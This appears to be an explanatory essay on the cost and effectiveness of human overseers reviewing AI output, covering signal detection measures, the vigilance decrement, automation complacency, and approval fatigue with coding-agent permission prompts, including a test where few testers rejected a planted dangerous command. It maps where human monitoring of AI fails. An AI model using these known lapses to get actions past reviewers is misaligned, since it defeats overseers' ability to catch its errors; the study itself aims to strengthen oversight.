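# What It Costs an Organization to Keep a Human Overseer in Work Done Mostly by AI

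## What a human overseer is asked to do

A human overseer is assigned to monitor an AI system and to step in when its output or action would cause harm. Organizations appoint overseers because AI systems make errors that nobody can fully predict, and in some fields because the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The job is older than modern AI. Psychologists and engineers spent decades studying people who watched over autopilots in cockpits and automatic controllers in industrial control rooms, and much of what is known about oversight comes from that research.

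Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims. Each draft contains a decision to pay or refuse, an amount and a short justification. A reviewer (an overseer whose work comes as separate items to check) approves, corrects or sends back 400 drafts a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves 72 seconds per claim.

Real workplaces come close to this. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes the use of AI on more than 200 stories a day, with a person checking every one. Trattner says the check takes little effort for whoever did the work. The claims reviewer did none of the work, so each of the 400 files is unfamiliar. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists a similar task. Participants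 had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

### Approving, monitoring and standing by

No decision reaches a customer until the claims reviewer approves it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in this position a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. If the company changed one setting so that decisions went out by default while the reviewer watched on a screen, with the power to stop or alter any of them, the reviewer would become a switch. Most writers call the gate a "human in the loop" and the switch a "human on the loop". The two are adjacent on a widely used scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human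 vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the person's role in kind. It also changes the effect of inattention, because a manager will notice the queue that builds up when a reviewer walks away from a gate, whereas a switch left unattended lets decisions keep going out, including the wrong ones.

An overseer does not have to monitor the system live. They may read its logs once a week, which can improve later decisions but cannot undo those already made. Or they may set limits beforehand, such as barring the system from refusing claims above a certain sum on its own.

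An overseer may instead be asked to stand by while the system works, and to take over the work when it fails or meets a case beyond its competence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this handover and rank it as the least demanding aim of oversight, below detecting errors and "synergy", in which person and system together do better than either alone.

One person often holds several of these roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself, is usually also its only overseer. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because a person whose action the process needs is part of that process and may lack the distance to judge it. They define an overseer as someone who is prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene,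 so as to reduce the risk substantially, which means that clicking "approve" does not make someone an overseer.

### Four conditions, and who has to supply them

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that an overseer must meet. The employer controls most of what these conditions require.

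Causal power means that the overseer can change what happens. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a system that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard its ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where others ignore the overseer's actions by default. The insurance company therefore needs a reject button and someone to act on the rejection before the letter goes out.

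Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which remedy would help. The claims reviewer needs knowledge of insurance, training that includes examples of the system's mistakes, and the original file as well as the AI's summary. The reviewer also needs time, since a person with 72 seconds may have every document available and read none of them. Sterz and colleagues add that seeing the system's answer first can bias a person's judgement towards it, so an employer may want reviewers to form their own view of some cases before seeing the draft.

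An overseer has self-control when they can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Sleep loss and tedium can both undermine it. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, Sterz and colleagues consider the oversight ineffective, even if the overseer is conscientious. The remedy is to adjust shift lengths, breaks and the design of the job.

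Finally, overseers have fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk. Few overseers are malicious, but many have competing interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings by the AI, when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Employers create such conflicts without meaning to. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and Sterz and colleagues note that having to file a report after every override may discourage overrides.

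An overseer needs all four, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. A well-trained, well-rested reviewer cannot prevent errors if the company ignores their rejections. Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, a company that withholds any of these three is wrong to blame the reviewer for a missed error. Their account is conceptual. It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and leaves open how much is enough in a given workplace, which has to be measured.

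### Hits, false alarms and d′

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to analyse oversight. Psychologists of perception use this theory to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, and for an overseer the signal is an error.

Suppose 5% of the AI's drafts are wrong before anyone checks them. This share is the error rate, p. Of the day's 400 drafts, 20 are wrong and 380 are correct. The reviewer flags 15 of the wrong drafts (hits), passes the other 5 (misses), and flags 19 of the correct ones (false alarms). The hit rate is then 15/20, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 19/380, or 5%.

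Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this reviewer, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is about 2.32. The formula assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, usually weak for correct drafts and stronger for wrong ones. The strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct drafts and one for wrong drafts, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. The reviewer flags any draft whose impression exceeds a personal cutoff. Moving the cutoff changes both rates but not the curves, as the table shows for a reviewer of constant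 ability.

| Reviewer's cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct drafts flagged (of 380) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only glaring cases | 50% | 1% | 10 | 4 | 2.32 |
| As in the example | 75% | 5% | 15 | 19 | 2.32 |
| Flags when in doubt | 90% | 15% | 18 | 57 | 2.32 |
| Flags at the least doubt | 95% | 25% | 19 | 95 | 2.32 |

The reviewer gets no better at telling right from wrong down the table, although a manager who counted only caught errors would see steady improvement. Between the second row and the last, the company catches four more errors, but somebody has to reopen 76 more correct decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to people checking AI-assisted work and notes that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious. It proposes mixing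 true but surprising statements in with the errors and scoring false alarms as well.

Flagging more can still be the right policy. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule, under which the best cutoff depends on how rare errors are and on the money lost and harm done by each kind of mistake. With 19 correct drafts for every wrong one, the rarity of errors favors approving, while the losses from a miss favor flagging. Counting only the losses from misses and false alarms, the best cutoff is at 75% and 5% when a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm, and in the last row when it is nearly sixty times as bad. The company can decide how to weigh these losses and instruct the reviewer accordingly.

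A reviewer who caught 90% of errors while still flagging only 5% of correct drafts would have a d′ of 2.93. To raise d′ to that level, the wrong drafts have to look more different from the correct ones, which depends on the reviewer's epistemic access. Telling the reviewer to be more careful with the cutoff won't achieve this. Gaube and colleagues divide epistemic access into whether the information that reveals an error is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly.

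The simple formula assumes that the two curves have the same spread, which they may not, and a single d′ averages over very different errors, such as a misplaced decimal point and a plausible but invented policy clause. Twenty errors is also a small sample, so one day's hit rate will often differ from the reviewer's true rate by ten percentage points by chance alone. In ordinary work, the company learns of the five misses only if someone checks again or a customer complains.

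### The ironies of automation

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer's ability stays constant. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to expect it to fall. She was writing about process plants and flight decks, but her argument applies to automation generally. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the human operator. Those remaining tasks tend to be abnormal cases that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so the work requires more skill than average.

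Yet the operator has had less practice than before. Physical skills decay without use. Operators develop their knowledge of how a process behaves by applying it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily the less often they need it. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency does not have that time. This makes it hard to accept that handover is the least demanding form of oversight, at least where the person has to act fast.

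The company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought that a person could at best judge whether the computer's decisions looked acceptable, and called this job "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

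Assessors in the insurance office used to decide thousands of routine claims, which taught them what an ordinary claim looks like and so how to recognize an odd one. A reviewer with ten years of that experience may do well for some time, but a new recruit who has only approved drafts has nothing similar to draw on. Bainbridge foresaw the same problem in 1983, when former manual operators monitored automated plants and the systems were "riding on their skills". On this view, the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

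Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to today's AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from people using AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays or code. Bainbridge's mechanism plausibly affects an assigned reviewer too, but how quickly it does so and how much practice can counter it are empirical questions.

### Costs outside the budget, and nominal oversight

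The insurance company budgets for the reviewer's salary but not for the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who is less alert at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning earns the same salary, and the cost of the lower alertness appears months later as a complaint, a lawsuit or an overpayment, probably in another department's accounts. Lost skill costs nothing until someone needs it. Absence costs money straight away, but it is recorded under sick pay or recruitment, where nobody connects it with the decision to have a person check AI drafts all day. Bainbridge had already noted that poor health and low job satisfaction bring high indirect costs through absenteeism. Where employees oversee the AI agents they use themselves, the budget doesn't even include a salary for oversight, because the checking is an unpriced part of another job.

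A company that looks only at the reviewer's salary can save money by giving the same reviewer more drafts. The record will look no worse, because every decision will still carry a name and a time of approval. At some point, though, the oversight becomes nominal, meaning that it is on record but would not catch or stop the errors it exists for. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, draws a similar line. It calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and distinguishes a person with real power to monitor from a symbolic gesture (EDPS, 2025).

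The "would" in the definition refers to what a reviewer would do with a defective output, even if none appears. If all 400 drafts in a day are correct, an attentive reviewer and one who has stopped reading both approve all 400, and their approval logs are the same. But Baum and Laux say the attentive reviewer would have prevented a defective output.

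## Why attention falls during long monitoring

A reviewer can stop reading without deciding to. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and highly motivated. In his laboratory, Mackworth had subjects watch a clock hand move in regular steps around a blank white background for two hours. Occasionally the hand jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it.

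Psychologists call the fall in detection over a monitoring session the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's experiment, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research for the crews of armored vehicles. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A manager's email asking the claims team to take more care is therefore unlikely to help.

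In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had students respond to targets while steering in a driving simulator, and some measures of performance worsened even within a session of about 12 minutes. The usual curve, steep at first and then flatter, describes the average of a group. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals seldom follow it closely, so a 30-minute limit for everyone is a rough rule at best.

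### What makes the decline steeper

People detect fewer signals when the signals are rare, faint, brief or unpredictable. The pace of ordinary events matters at least as much. Detection declines more over a session for someone who inspects an event every two seconds than for someone who inspects one every twelve, even if the same proportion of events are signals.

The effect of memory load is less certain. Performance usually declines more steeply when people must compare what they see with a remembered standard than when everything they need is on the screen. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, tested both kinds of task for 40 minutes, using pairs of colored letters and adjusting the display time to each person's ability. Performance declined more steeply on the memory version only when the researchers applied a response deadline in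 their analysis, counting slow answers as misses. Memory load may therefore do most of its harm when time is short, including under a quota of 400 drafts a day, which works much like a deadline.

Adding more to watch has had opposite effects in different experiments. In one with three displays, performance began to decline from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A reviewer whose performance stays steady all day may therefore have been performing poorly from the start.

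Some features of the claims reviewer's job make attention more likely to fall, and others make it less likely. With 20 wrong drafts in eight hours, errors arrive at 2.5 an hour, compared with about 30 signals an hour in the classic laboratory curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce. The reviewer also has to remember the policy rules. But one draft every 72 seconds is very slow by laboratory standards, and each draft stays on the screen until the reviewer has dealt with it.

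### Depleted, bored or unpersuaded

Psychologists still disagree about why attention falls. According to the oldest of the main current theories, watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can replenish it. If so, performance should decline more steeply on harder tasks, which it often does. Rest should restore performance, but switching to other demanding work should not help much.

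According to underload theories, attention drifts to other thoughts because a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do. If so, more varied work should improve detection, and an interruption could help even if it isn't restful. Mackworth's telephone call seems to fit this account better than the first, since a phone call replaces one mental effort with another. People also report more mind-wandering as a session goes on.

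A third group of theories attributes the decline to motivation and control. In the opportunity-cost model, people keep weighing the value of the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, mostly without noticing. Their capacity for attention is intact, but they direct it elsewhere. If so, rewards or an interesting task should keep performance up, and a break should do little for someone who returns to work that still seems pointless. In a related account, the mind wanders by default, and the control needed to keep it on the task weakens with time.

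The idea of a depleted resource is hard to take literally, because the brain's energy use changes very little between working on a task and resting, as Chong and Baldwin (2021) note in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. They also describe a study in which turning driving into a game, with rewards for doing it well, delayed drivers' fatigue. Hemmerich and colleagues are more cautious about incentives, citing evidence that rewards improved performance only briefly.

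In the most recent overview, in *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) lean towards motivation as the explanation. They describe new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the fall in performance. But they conclude that several causes interact, and Klein and Feltmate likewise expect no single explanation to cover every case. Employers therefore have no single theory to guide their choice of remedies. Breaks make some sense under all three explanations. Giving the reviewer more to do is risky, because it should help someone who is bored but harm someone who is exhausted.

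### The strain of watching

Watching a screen on which little happens can be stressful and tiring, even though it looks like rest. In a 1971 experiment described by the National Academies, people spent three hours either watching for a light to get brighter or working buttons, levers and pedals in response to a stream of signals. Adrenaline and noradrenaline, two stress hormones, rose during both tasks. In another study, reported fatigue rose by 120 percent over a 40-minute watch. On NASA's standard workload questionnaire, people generally rate monitoring as a higher workload than mental arithmetic, mainly because it is mentally demanding and frustrating.

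A remedy that improves detection may not reduce this strain. In one experiment, brief whiffs of peppermint helped people catch more signals, but they found the task just as demanding and stressful as before. A company that tracked only its reviewers' hit rates would not see this strain.

### Flagging less or seeing less

A reviewer who catches fewer errors at 4 p.m. than at 9 a.m. may have become worse at telling wrong drafts from right ones, which is a drop in d′. The reviewer may instead have become more reluctant to flag drafts, which raises the cutoff for flagging but leaves d′ unchanged.

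Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people who monitor for long periods become less sensitive to signals or adopt a stricter cutoff for reporting them. That year Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter cutoff and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman later reviewed the literature and concluded that sensitivity declined only when events came fast and the task relied on memory. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

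Some of those losses in sensitivity may be artifacts of how d′ is calculated. Thomson and colleagues argued that people in many modern vigilance tests raise almost no false alarms. When their cutoff for reporting a target becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms can hardly fall any further, so the calculated d′ drops even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and mixed in lures, such as words for animals without four legs. Comparing responses to targets with responses to lures alone showed a shift in the cutoff but no change in sensitivity.

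Lapses complicate the measurement further because they can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the claims reviewer approves one draft in five without reading it and judges the rest as well as before. The hit rate falls from 75% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4%, so the calculated d′ falls from 2.32 to about 2.00. Newer methods estimate lapses separately, and a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez and colleagues, found changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that many measured losses of sensitivity could be artifacts, but they don't think this justifies ruling out real losses in every kind of task.

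Lapses in attention are a separate problem for an employer, because a reviewer who isn't reading won't benefit from a new instruction about the cutoff or a better display.

### When errors are rare

The rarity of targets also makes people miss them, even when they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often one appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures, which agree with the fourfold rise reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

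In Wolfe's later model, people who rarely find a target give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one, though they remain just as able to tell targets from other items. Sometimes they miss a target because they press the button for "nothing here" out of habit.

Experts can also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of this effect even among novices, possibly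 because the search was easy.

In AI oversight, then, a more accurate system can make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose, for illustration, that Wolfe's miss rates applied to claims. If the system got half of the 400 drafts wrong, the reviewer would catch 186 errors and miss 14. If a more accurate system got 1% wrong, the reviewer would catch about three and miss about one. The company is far better off with the more accurate system because fewer errors reach customers, but it now pays for 400 checks to catch about three errors, and the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors.

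The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. Planting errors in a reviewer's queue is a similar method for the workplace.

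### Breaks, rotation and more active work

In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. But not every study finds that breaks help, and fixed break times may not be best. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a trial in which one group of airport baggage screeners worked the usual 20 minutes and another worked for up to 60 but could choose to take a break. Both groups detected the same percentage of simulated threats, although detection fell over time when bags came quickly. Screeners reported feeling more engaged when they could decide when to stop.

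This evidence weakly supports a strict 20-minute limit and better supports letting reviewers pause when they need to. Reviewers can make little use of that freedom if pausing puts them behind on their quota or nobody covers the queue.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers of AI agents between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and dividing long jobs into shifts. Rotation should relieve monotony, but the task people switch to matters. In a study described by the National Academies, people worked three consecutive 12-hour days, with four one-hour watches a day and data entry in between. They grew more drowsy and strained over each day and over the week, especially when the data entry was heavy. Similarly, a reviewer who switches from AI drafts to a full inbox is not resting.

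The evidence for shorter watches comes mostly from studies of people who have to spot something before it disappears. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty took longer and longer to spot pop-up targets, and the researchers suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

In several experiments, people performed better when the work was more active, with more varied targets, additional steps, or control over the pace. Asking the reviewer to enter the correct payment before seeing the AI's figure would be one such step, although results from experiments with flashing lights may not transfer to it. Feedback also has good support. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, report that its benefit carried over into later sessions without feedback. They found contradictory results across the many other remedies they reviewed, from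 music to mild electrical stimulation of the brain.

### From the radar screen to the claims office

Some critics, notably the psychologist Peter Hancock, think the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose a dull task and nothing depends on the outcome. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers monitoring automated cars also detect fewer critical events over time, and that similar declines occur in surveillance and military monitoring. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tested 52 people for two hours on a simulated, highly automated radar display, participants took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

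In the best test in skilled staff, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers detected, however, did not fall over as many as 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th, so there were fewer false alarms. Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. Their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms (d′) held steady, while their cutoff for recalling a woman became stricter. After a break, they went back to recalling more women.

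Easier cases later in a session seem unlikely to explain the pattern, because in part of the data two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders and both showed it. However, a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found that cancer detection fell by about 5% in relative terms over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The study lacked data on missed cancers and could not rule out that radiologists had set difficult cases aside for later.

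These readers worked at much the same pace as the claims reviewer, averaging 69 seconds a case, and they were looking for something present in about one case in a hundred. But they set their own pace, chose their own breaks and knew how a miss could harm a patient. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suspect that these conditions help explain the result, along with the fact that a mammogram stays visible, unlike a blip on a radar screen. They warn against assuming that the result holds for other kinds of work.

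If they are right, how well attention holds up depends on the form of oversight. A reviewer who acts as a gate checks drafts that wait for approval, and could keep detecting errors for hours under good conditions. An overseer who acts as a switch, watching decisions go out and stopping the bad ones in time, has a job much closer to Mackworth's clock, so that person's employer should worry more about the laboratory findings. A strict quota makes the reviewer's job more like the overseer's because it limits the time for each draft.

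No published experiment appears to have measured how people's ability to detect errors in AI output changes over a session. Existing studies offer only indirect evidence. In one by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but we can't tell from this whether they did worse at the end than at the beginning. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) collected accounts from people who use AI agents. Some described staying busy in an exchange without thinking about its content, and some had not noticed at the time that they were checking less. Reviewers' own sense of how alert they are is therefore a poor guide to when they need a break. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers get worse during a session would have to compare their hit rates and false-alarm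 rates hour by hour, on drafts whose errors it already knows.

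## Why people defer to a system that is usually right

A reviewer fresh from a break may still approve a wrong draft because the last fifty were fine. This is called automation complacency, where people check an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, comes from time spent watching, so a break that revives a tired reviewer may do nothing for a complacent one.

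Automation bias concerns what people do with the system's advice. If the AI drafts a refusal that cites a nonexistent policy clause and the reviewer approves it, the reviewer has acted on wrong advice, which researchers call a commission error. If the AI is supposed to mark suspicious claims but leaves a forged invoice unmarked, a reviewer who therefore never opens the invoice makes an omission error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors in aviation and monitoring work with older automation, and cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

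Complacency often leads to omission errors, but a reviewer can also read the whole file, notice something odd, and drop the objection because the AI's answer sounds confident. Making reviewers open the file helps with complacency but does little for those who read it and then trust the AI over their own reading.

### How checking declines

Complacency starts with a run of correct outputs, which even a mediocre system will produce. If an AI gets 5% of drafts wrong at random, about a third of stretches of 20 drafts contain no errors. At 1%, six in ten stretches of 50 contain no errors. After such a run, the reviewer turns to work that seems more pressing, such as a difficult file or the inbox, and checks fewer drafts or fewer parts of each.

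Usually nobody tells reviewers which errors they missed, so the system's record looks better than it is. If a system is wrong in 5% of drafts, a reviewer who catches 75% of the errors finds one in 3.75% of drafts. If the reviewer relaxes and catches half, that figure falls to 2.5%, and if they catch a quarter, it falls to 1.25%. As their checking gets less careful, a reviewer who judges the AI by the errors they find will conclude that it is improving, which seems to justify checking even less carefully.

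Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people were worse at catching an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied in reliability.

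Tiredness can't explain the gap, because both groups worked for the same length of time. High reliability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, since some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor. They may have felt able to look elsewhere because the automation was predictable. When the researchers removed the manual tasks and left only the monitoring, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was. A claims reviewer whose only job is to check should therefore be less prone to complacency than someone who supervises an AI agent while doing other work, although the sessions were much shorter than a full day of checking.

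*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices, mostly when other tasks competed for attention. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias also affected experts and novices, in teams as well as individually, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A company therefore can't assume that senior staff are immune, or that adding a second reviewer who sees the same AI answer will solve the problem.

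### Recruiters and radiologists

Complacency can also follow from a simple calculation about effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is

s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score carries no information, and the larger a is, the more the score reveals. The recruiter can go by the score, or can pay a cost in effort and get the answer right for certain. Effort is worth its cost only when the score leaves enough doubt. The table shows what the model implies if checking a candidate costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to the recruiter.

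| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates decided without checking | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 88% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 94% | 88% | 2.2% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, replacing an AI that is 65% accurate with one that is 75% accurate almost triples the number of wrong decisions, because the recruiter checks fewer candidates. Above a certain accuracy, the AI is good enough to make up for the reduced checking. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model exaggerates the effect by assuming that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong.

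Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job. They judged only mathematical ability, for which he had real test scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a poorer one or none, and told them which kind they had. Compared with recruiters who had the poorer AI, those with the good one spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations more often and judged candidates less accurately. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects.

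The loss of accuracy was small, however. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the study's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the poorer AI and 74.4% with the good one. The difference was clearer in a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but even there it was barely statistically significant. The descriptions of the two AIs also differed by only a few words and a number ("about 85%" of recommendations correct against "about 75%"). Collins therefore doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He adds that the good AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Recruiters who used it lost about 11 percentage points by overriding it, so it is hard to conclude that they deferred too much.

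In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one was on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

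The recruiters followed the AI too little, and the radiologists followed it too much. Neither group was good at telling which of its answers to trust, so advice to "trust the AI less" would have helped the radiologists but harmed the recruiters.

### Checking a coding agent

In more recent experiments, people check work that an AI has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a built-in check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions had warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

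Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to look over its own code. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

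Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did, so familiarity with the tool did not make up for knowing less about the work.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits the idea that recent success reduces checking.

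People also defer more when disagreeing takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favorable view of AI. In the claims office, approving a draft takes one click, while correcting it may require a new amount and a written reason. An employer can reduce that difference at little expense.

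### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, perhaps dozens of times an hour. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Despite the name, this can happen to someone who isn't tired, who may approve the first prompt of the morning without reading it closely because the previous thousand were harmless.

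Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee felt the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

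People ration their attention somewhat sensibly. About three quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This works as long as people can tell which requests are dangerous, but one interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they didn't expect.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so neither figure shows that anyone is careless. Testing whether people would stop a bad request requires sending them one.

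Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts as rarely as real users do (3%), their d′ would be about 0.8, against 2.32 for the claims reviewer described earlier. Since the commands were clearly dangerous, most of the testers who approved them probably hadn't read them.

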